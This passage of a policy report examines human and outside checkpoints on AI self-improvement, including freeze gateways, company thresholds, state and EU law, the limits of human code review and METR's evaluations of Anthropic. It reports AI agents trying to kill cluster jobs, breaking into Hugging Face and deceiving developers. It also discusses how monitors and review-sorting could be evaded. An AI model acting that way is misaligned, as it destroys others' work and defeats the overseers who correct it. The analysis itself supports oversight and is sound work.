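The gateway writes the tamper-evident log, so the model never reports on itself, and a copy is kept outside the company. Any monitoring system can freeze a run immediately, without approval. Only a human member of the external panel can lift the freeze, so even senior company staff cannot override it. A human must always sign off before a successor is created or promoted. The proposal also includes a supervisory monitor, internal audit, an escalation team, external auditors, protection for whistleblowers and a new government body.

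The proposal is strongest where most approval schemes are weak, in what happens when nobody acts. A frozen run stays frozen until the panel lifts the freeze, and a company under commercial pressure can argue with the panel but cannot overrule it. The article is less specific about who signs the written cases and approves the successors. It requires people for both, but specifies outsiders only for lifting freezes. If company staff can approve a successor, the only outside checks on promotion are the second monitor's approval and the chance that some monitor freezes the run.

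Ginns and colleagues worked through on paper how the structure would handle five hypothetical incidents, each based on something AI systems have done in real experiments. It stopped three before they took effect, but two got through, at least at first. Three out of five is not a success rate, because the designers chose the incidents themselves and there was no working gateway or model trying to get past it. The two failures are more informative than the three successes because they occurred even under the designers' own assumptions about how each part would perform.

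Sorting actions into tiers looks like a weak point because it happens before the project starts, and people can only sort the actions they expect. Suppose an action that should need a written case ends up in the routine tier, where the second monitor checks a random 5% of actions. That monitor will miss the action 95% of the time. If the harm takes 20 separate routine steps, the monitor has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of checking at least one, but any one step may look harmless by itself. The company's own monitor checks all 20, but it is also the monitor most likely to share the model's blind spots.

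False alarms could overload the panel that reviews freezes. If a company's agents take ten million actions a day and the monitors wrongly freeze a run once per million actions, the panel would have ten false alarms to examine each day, in addition to any real ones. It would need technical staff at all hours who understand the company's research and do not work for the company. With too few of them, the panel would either delay harmless work or start lifting freezes without much thought. Reviewers may also be unable to judge what they receive, a problem that affects every human checkpoint.

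The design also requires a competitor's model to inspect a developer's most sensitive research, and the paper acknowledges that the company would have to be willing, or legally required, to allow this. The government body in the design does not exist. A company acting alone could still adopt the gateway, the tiers, the written cases and the sign-off for successors, but it would take a law to create an outside panel that the company has no power to dismiss.

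### Other ways to draw the line

In July 2026, the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer proposed a different scheme in an article that the website Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished as *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026). The article criticises the OpenAI and Anthropic proposals for starting from a model's capability and the risk of catastrophe without breaking up the loop itself. It sorts AI systems into five levels.

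| Level | What the system does | What the scheme requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research and development | No extra limits |
| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and stored logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and modifies structures | Limits on resources and permissions, and compulsory outside testing |
| 4 | Takes on most of the development process | A special licence and continuous audit |
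| 5 | Full RSI | No unsupervised development; the highest security and joint international evaluation for every experiment |

Four gates accompany the levels. The capability gate limits a system's permission to modify itself or do original research. The resource gate controls its use of key resources. At the evaluation gate, the developer splits the stages of the loop so that no single system can complete it alone. The deployment gate requires human approval for every major change. The article also recommends tamper-proof logs, prompt reporting of anomalies, real access to models for outside bodies, named people who are responsible, and liability insurance that increases with the level.

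This scheme sorts whole systems rather than individual actions, as Ginns and colleagues do. Sorting systems gives a regulator something to license, but it is hard to apply to a company that uses the same model for work at levels 1 to 3 in one afternoon. The boundary of level 4 is also uncertain. Claude leads only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development but takes part in most of it, so whether Anthropic would need the special licence depends on whether "takes on most of the process" means leading the work or taking part in it. Sorting actions avoids this problem, but a thousand individually routine actions can have a combined effect that is not routine.

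The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, looks at how a developer sets up the system. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series on RSI, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The Institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* counts a change as RSI only if it makes the system meaningfully more capable and the improved system then uses the gain to make further improvements. By that standard, an agent that repairs a broken training job is doing routine development, even if it works alone overnight.

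The practical advantage of a threshold based on configuration is that an inspector can read a script to see whether it promotes models without human approval, instead of measuring how intelligent the model is. But judging whether a model is "meaningfully more capable" still requires that measurement, and a developer could split one loop into several projects that each look routine. Speed is another difficulty. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which funds the work, expects RSI to compress years of AI development into days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches RSI initiative*. At that pace, a reviewer who took a week over each successor would set the speed of the whole process, and there would be strong pressure to remove that reviewer.

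OpenAI's account of its own practice in the September report is less formal than any of these. People choose the research topics and which findings to follow up, and they make the final decisions on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among the company's goals. The word "finding" suggests that OpenAI does not consider the question settled.

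These statements describe who currently makes decisions about the research goal, the large run and release, but they do not specify checkpoints. They do not commit OpenAI to any particular evidence, give a reviewer the right to refuse, or establish what happens when nobody decides. They also do not mention changes to the tests, for which Ginns and colleagues would require a written case.

### Company thresholds for automated research

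OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published safety frameworks that include capability thresholds for automated AI research. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop, so it is a trigger in the sense used above. The table simplifies the 2025 wording.

| Framework | Threshold | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | High: the effect of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls to a "High" standard |
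| | Critical: fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | AI R&D-4: full automation of an entry-level remote researcher's work | Stronger security, and a written case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
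| | AI R&D-5: two years of average progress in one year | A still higher security standard, as a minimum |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Acceleration: AI progress speeds up substantially compared with historical rates | Stronger protection of the weights |
| | Automation: a model can replace any Google team working on AI, at similar cost | Still stronger protection of the weights |

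To quantify its higher threshold, Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power used for the best models, which reflects better algorithms as well as more hardware, grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of such progress in one would be a roughly thousandfold increase (35²). Ginns and colleagues cite METR's finding that benchmark scores at Anthropic have grown at about twice their historical rate since October 2025, so whether the company has crossed a threshold of this kind is now a practical question.

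The commitments are mostly about protecting model weights from theft. That addresses the risk of someone stealing a model able to do AI research, but it does little about a model that stays where it is and trains a flawed successor. Anthropic's written case about misaligned goals and OpenAI's promise to halt do bear on the loop itself. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision also extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced machine learning research abilities. The other commitments could be met in full without a person ever approving a promotion.

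Each threshold also leaves room for judgement. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The High threshold depends on a system's effect on every researcher compared with 2024, rather than on the tasks it can do, so reaching this similar-sounding goal does not determine whether the system is classified as High.

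OpenAI's experience with cybersecurity shows how a capability threshold can trigger restrictions. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI had begun the tighter research restrictions on that evidence, before it was sure, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. Acting early was sensible because waiting for certainty would have let the model work under weaker controls.

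Each company chooses its own thresholds, runs the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can rewrite the rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. Google's governance councils review the response when one of its models reaches an alert level.

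Companies have used this freedom. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new version dropped the earlier promise to hold back unilaterally if safeguards fell behind, and added regular public risk reports. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Revising a rule in light of experience is reasonable, but a company has the strongest reason to revise a threshold just as one of its models approaches it.

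Outsiders may not even know who does the assessing. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). For a checkpoint, the possibility of such a dispute matters more than who is right. If the rules named the person who has to approve, outsiders would at least know whom to ask.

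### What the law requires before and during internal use

Legislators have mostly written rules for products, and these rules are a poor fit for a model used only by its developer. Rules in the European Union, California and New York partly cover such models.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing in advance, this duty can apply before training ends. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine model providers from August 2026.

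How far these duties apply to internal use is debatable. The Act mentions risks that stem from a model's development, but it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages at the start, suggests that a model used purely for internal processes does not count as being on the market unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights. A company could present a model that only trains other models as internal research, and a regulator could respond that the model is essential to the product it helps to build. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, and these must include loss of control.

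The Act's article on human oversight applies to a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, that does not include training pipelines. A bank that scores loan applications with AI may therefore have a clearer legal duty to let a person intervene than a laboratory that lets AI approve its own successor.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. They must also send the state's Office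 of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they have set another reasonable schedule.

SB 53 lets each developer decide what its checkpoint requires, but a developer that breaks its own published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it can no longer quietly revise thresholds that are part of the framework. Cautious developers might respond by writing vaguer frameworks.

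The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) had called for broader and faster reporting, in which developers would rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research. A quarterly summary could arrive several training rounds after such a risk appears.

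OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the computing thresholds in the law. Its *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI can therefore go beyond the law in one document without binding itself to do so in the other, and readers have to check which document contains a promise before relying on it.

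New York's RAISE Act will add a second state regime when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Under all three laws, a developer may let an AI system create and promote its successor without a person's approval, if the developer meets its other duties and has not promised otherwise in its own framework.

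## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

A person's approval protects a pipeline only if that person would notice a problem and refuse to approve it. Most measurements of this come from coding, where software records who approved what and researchers can plant faults to see who finds them.

### More work than people can read

Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, work the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. If that engineer had spent every working hour of the month reading the fixes, they would have had about 13 minutes for each.

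OpenAI counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August. By October the average was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI, and more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. Running time is a poor measure of useful output, but nobody can closely follow four agents at once. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, which would leave fewer people to check more work.

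Reviewers of open-source code have made fewer comments per line as code output has grown. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from 224 organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, the same share as before. But compared with early 2024, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate on those changes and to 36% on changes with traces of AI.

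The amount of code nearly tripled while comments per line fell by more than half, so the total number of comments grew by at most 30%. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a median by a pooled rate, but it suggests that reviewers worked about as hard as before and spread their attention over far more code. Some of the fall in comments per line could also have harmless causes, such as long stretches of routine code that need no comment.

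Accounts that submit changes in bulk got the least attention. People reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026, although the rate was nearer 40% in projects active throughout. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-written pull requests in its GitHub data received no review, and that other agents did most of the reviewing that took place. When people took part, they often steered an agent instead of judging the result themselves. Bodkin and colleagues probably found higher rates because they counted only merged changes, mostly from prominent AI developers.

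For some actions, a review afterwards comes too late to prevent damage. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automatic filter stopped the commands before they ran, which a person reading the log an hour later could not have done.

### Work that is hard to judge

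A reviewer with enough time may still lack the knowledge to see a fault. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers OpenAI case studies in which agents rewrote scientific programs. One new genomics program ran almost 60 times faster than the established tool on a test section of the genome, which anyone can check by timing both programs. But across the case studies, the agents could not reliably judge whether their own work was scientifically correct, so people who knew the science had to judge it.

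OpenAI's own researchers made similar complaints in interviews for the company's November report, criticising the agents' research judgement and "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. The intervention figures in section 1 suggest that many of the agents' successes on longer tasks also depended on someone who could tell that the agent needed help.

Scientists do seem to scrutinise AI output more when a task needs more expertise. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists exchanged with ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. The figure excludes any checking they did outside the chat.

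Relying on AI can also erode the expertise that review requires. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, who had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Bodkin and colleagues also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

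Even an expert can struggle to find problems when the work arrives as a polished summary. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes an assessment of 135 papers written by AI agents, which found integrity defects in 114 of them. No paper met all the criteria set by scientists. The study also suggests that checking the final manuscript, which is often all a busy reviewer sees, has limits.

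Mathematics is easier to inspect than a training experiment, because a proof has to set out its steps. The day after OpenAI released a large set of AI-written results in October 2026, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that had undermined one argument and the work built on it. It revised fourteen others the same day. A training experiment produces code, logs and a summary, and the summary may skip the step that went wrong. A model's written reasoning could show that step, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming less reliable for oversight.

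When work is hard to inspect, it is also hard to tell whether people are checking less or models are failing less. Anthropic's staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, and either explanation could account for this. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a Claude judge decides which sessions succeeded, based on whether Claude completed the task without needing correction. A session can therefore count as a success even if it contains a fault that neither the user nor the judge noticed.

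### The habit of approving

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, used to ask for permission before most commands that could change something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

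A high approval rate is weak evidence of how well people review commands, because if 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

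Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose, and an engineer guarding a month of work might read more carefully. But even if that engineer caught three times as many dangerous commands, more than half would still get through.

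Keeping both the classifier and the person would have helped surprisingly little. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of commands overall. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, instead of 89.0% with the classifier alone. Presumably some commands looked harmless to both.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for whole tasks, but only 3% of individual commands. They see a plan once, before the work starts, and it concerns something they care about. Many of the plan rejections must be matters of taste, so the 39% does not measure how often people would spot a harmful plan. The difference between the two rates does show that the same users who click through prompts will stop and refuse when the question seems worth answering.

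### Reviewing with the help of a model

In AI-assisted review, a model reads the work first and flags parts for a person to check. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the codebase before it can merge. In a test on past changes, the tool flagged about a third of the bugs that had gone on to cause incidents on claude.ai and missed the rest. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the result is good evidence that a model can add to human review. It is weaker evidence that a model could replace human review, because the sample contains none of the bugs that people caught.

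AI models can read material that human reviewers skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* journals. One praised a model for finding a possible error in a paper's core data by examining code that a human reviewer "would not open up". But another said they had not read all the code, so they could not be certain that the model was right. A third used Claude Code to check a criticism that Claude had made.

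That last check could fail if the two models make the same mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this on a small scale by planting one bug in each of five short functions. Claude found all five when they were textbook errors, such as a wrong rule for leap years. When spotting the bug took specialist knowledge, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. One function interpolated a rate by the wrong method. In all five reviews of it, Claude complained about how the data was sorted but declared the code correct, so repeating the review with the same model did not help.

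A reviewer from a different model family might do better. Detection did vary between families in the experiment, but that comparison covered only five bugs, too few to show how much diversity helps. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes a better test: planting known defects in realistic changes and comparing reviews by the model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated one. A written specification also helps by telling the reviewer what the code should do. Without one, a model has to guess the purpose from the code, and may guess wrong if the code is faulty.

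Researchers and outside investigators who examine AI systems may rely on AI themselves. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies how AI reviewers handle patches that look plausible but are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, computed every statistic and drafted the paper. For one of the research questions, Claude models also wrote the reference answers, coded the reviews and settled disagreements, and no person checked those codes. Shen, Zhang and Wang each checked the labels on 30 of the 90 patches. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that METR and Redwood Research used an estimated $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models to investigate the incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Both organizations warned that relying on those models could weaken the investigation.

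A model could also advise on what to do next, which is closer to the judgement a reviewer needs. In Anthropic's test of this (section 1), the judge preferred the best model's next step over the researcher's in 64% of 129 cases where the researcher had taken a detour, but in about 20% of cases where the researcher had chosen well.

If a researcher goes wrong at a share m of all moments, and both figures hold generally, the judge would prefer the model in 64% × m + 20% × (1 − m) of cases. A researcher would therefore do worse by always following the model unless they were wrong more than about 68% of the time. With only 129 cases, sampling error also adds about eight points of uncertainty in either direction.

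Using a Claude model as the judge is a further weakness. The judge had information that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so it compared a known failure with an untested idea. The 20% result shows that the judge did not favour Claude in every case, though a smaller bias could remain. Such advice gives a reviewer good reason to reconsider a decision but cannot settle it, because nobody knows at the time whether the planned step will lead to a detour.

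### Choosing what people read

If people can read only a small part of the work, the number of harmful changes they catch depends heavily on which part they read. Suppose, for illustration, that agents produce 1,000 changes a day. Five reviewers check 100 of them at random, 20 each, and notice 60% of the harmful changes they see. On average they see a tenth of the harmful changes, so they catch 10% × 60% = 6% of all harmful changes.

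Suppose a sorting system sends reviewers only 50 changes, and those 50 include 80% of the harmful ones. The reviewers then catch 80% × 60% = 48% of all harmful changes. At 20 changes per reviewer, this takes half the staff. The table shows that the gain comes entirely from the sorting.

| Share of harmful changes among the 50 | Share that reviewers catch |
|---|---|
| 80% | 48% |
| 40% | 24% |
| 10% | 6% |
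| 5% (no better than chance) | 3% |
| 0% | 0% |

A sorter that finds only a tenth of the harmful changes does no better than the original random sample of 100. The worst case is plausible. If the model that sorts the changes shares the errors of the model that wrote them, the harmful changes it fails to recognise end up in the unread 950. An agent that had learned what triggers a review could also deliberately keep harmful changes from being reviewed.

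Attention matters as much as sorting. If reviewers noticed only 13.6% of the harmful changes they were shown, as Anthropic's testers did, they would catch only about 11% of all harmful changes even with the good sorter. Sending reviewers fewer changes could also help them notice more, if they use the time to read each one properly.

The developer can use the reviewers freed by the sorter to test it. Suppose they read 50 random changes a day from the 950 that the sorter passed, and that 10 of each day's 1,000 changes are harmful. If the sorter sends 80% of the harmful changes to review, two a day remain among the 950, and the freed reviewers should find about one over 20 working days. If it sends only 20%, eight a day remain, and they should find about five. They catch few harmful changes this way, but the developer needs their results to tell which row of the table applies.

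### Whether a few decisions are enough

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. On this view, human checkpoints will formally remain, but reviewers will approve whatever they are given. The testers who refused only 5% of dangerous commands late in a session were already close to doing this. Commercial pressure also encourages it, because careful review delays everyone else's work.

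Human review can work without anyone understanding every change. A person who decides only a few matters, such as whether to promote a model or replace a safety test, can spend days on each instead of seconds. The rejected plans in Claude Code support this, as does an experiment by Mosier and colleagues, cited by Bodkin and colleagues. In that experiment, people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and deferred less to automation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems by hand.

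The reply is right about habit and volume, but it doesn't solve the problem of evidence. Someone deciding on a promotion reads test results, and agents may have written the code that produced them. If that code wrongly counts evasive answers as refusals, a week of careful thought about the summary will not reveal the error. Reviewing a few decisions can be enough only if someone has also checked the tests behind them. People could realistically read the test code, since it is much smaller than everything the agents write.

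Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether people still understand the work. An independent auditor picks a piece of research and asks the people responsible to explain its design, code and results without help from AI. If they fail, any release that depends on the work pauses until they can explain it. If people could not explain a quarter of the work they were responsible for, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If they could not explain 5% of it, reaching the same chance would take 90 audits. The method is suited to detecting a widespread loss of understanding, but it would rarely find a single sabotaged change, since 17 random picks from 1,000 changes would include it only 1.7% of the time. It also has no track record yet, and a team could pass while still missing a subtle fault.

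A developer could test its promotion decisions more directly by occasionally giving reviewers the results of a model it knows has lost a safeguard. It could run only a few such tests, because promotions are rare. Even if reviewers refused all ten of ten such models, their true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 75%, since reviewers with that rate would refuse all ten about 6% of the time.

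## What evaluators outside the developer add

The people at a developer who approve a new model review evidence from the developer's own pipeline, and their employer usually wants the model approved. An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety case. It can ask for evidence that nobody inside thought to collect, and it can tell the public when the developer's argument is weak. In practice, the developer sets most of the terms under which the evaluator works.

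### The parts of independence

An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others. Its independence depends on who pays for the evaluation, who chooses the evaluator, what the evaluator may see, who controls publication, and what happens after a bad finding.

METR, the non-profit that assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026). Few auditors in any industry can afford to work without fees, but METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

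METR's position is weaker on selection, because Anthropic invited it in and could invite someone else next time. METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator can meet those conditions and still need the company's goodwill to do its work.

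Consequences for the developer are the part of outside evaluation most often missing. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. METR could only publish its findings, whereas a regulator might have ordered the repair and inspected it.

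### What an evaluator can examine

An evaluator that tests a model learns how it behaves under the test conditions. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. Such tests require little from the developer beyond access to the model, but models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The results also reveal little about how the developer made the model, so a human checkpoint could disappear from the training loop without changing them.

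Reviewing a safety case means reading the developer's argument and checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A few people can do this in a few weeks, and they can find errors that no test of the model would show. But the developer chooses the evidence, and if it left out a risk, the reviewers have to think of that risk themselves.

An evaluator examines the research process by reading internal measurements and interviewing staff. This is the most intrusive kind of evaluation, and the only one that can establish whether the self-improvement loop is speeding up, which models help build their successors, and whether people actually make the decisions the company assigns to them. METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 moved from reviewing documents towards this kind of examination.

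### The February 2026 risk report

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Most of its autonomy tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR accepts the conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate.

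The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tooling, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low.

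Five of the 16 employees first gave a different answer from the other eleven. Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question, and in its original review METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, though it received only summaries of them. Even without pressure, the procedure is flawed because Anthropic contacted only the people who gave worrying answers. The follow-ups could not reveal whether any of the other eleven had misread the question and wrongly given a reassuring answer.

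METR also criticised the survey's framing. The opening described the survey to employees as one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key table covered abilities "we don't expect to see". METR doubted that the answers were well calibrated in any case, because in its own earlier trial, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

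METR made a more basic objection to the argument itself. Anthropic treated full automation as the point at which the risk begins. METR replied that progress could already accelerate enormously if AI systems carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. A safety case that covers only full automation would miss this acceleration.

METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the original report. It had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. A model used only for research inside the company has no record of public use, so a reviewer would have little evidence besides a report like this one.

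The review had some effect. METR showed Anthropic a list of disagreements in March. In late April it showed Anthropic two versions of its review, one of the risk report as it stood and one that accounted for the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. It recommended a larger, more neutral survey with an answer option for probabilities below 1%, and direct measurements such as algorithmic efficiency over time. But when METR published in May, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

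### The August report and its private version

Anthropic's next report covered the models the company had on 15 July 2026. This time METR read a private version of the report as well as the public one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

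*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions, which gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR did its own calculation with the private figures, and one leading indicator gave a factor of 1.97.

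The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading because the gap of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty of any such estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Chan and Huamani quote METR's overall verdict that the public report "understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This finding required no new experiment, but it did require someone outside the company to read both versions and be free to say that they differed.

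However, METR did not publish the finding until 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the report covered. If Anthropic was progressing at nearly twice its earlier rate, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in about 30.

### Eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data

On the same day, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, AI usage and employee surveys. Anthropic could decline individual requests. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it worked from the company's records of how they performed.

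The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it rose after that.

| Analysis | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same under other analytical choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
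| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 therefore better reflects what can be established from the benchmarks.

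METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the first explanation is right, the true acceleration was smaller than 1.9.

The scores of unreleased models, which nobody outside the developer could have plotted, make it much harder to explain the data by a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a reader who saw only the public models could explain the data that way.

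METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.72 of the increase and other causes for about 0.18. METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher told it that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

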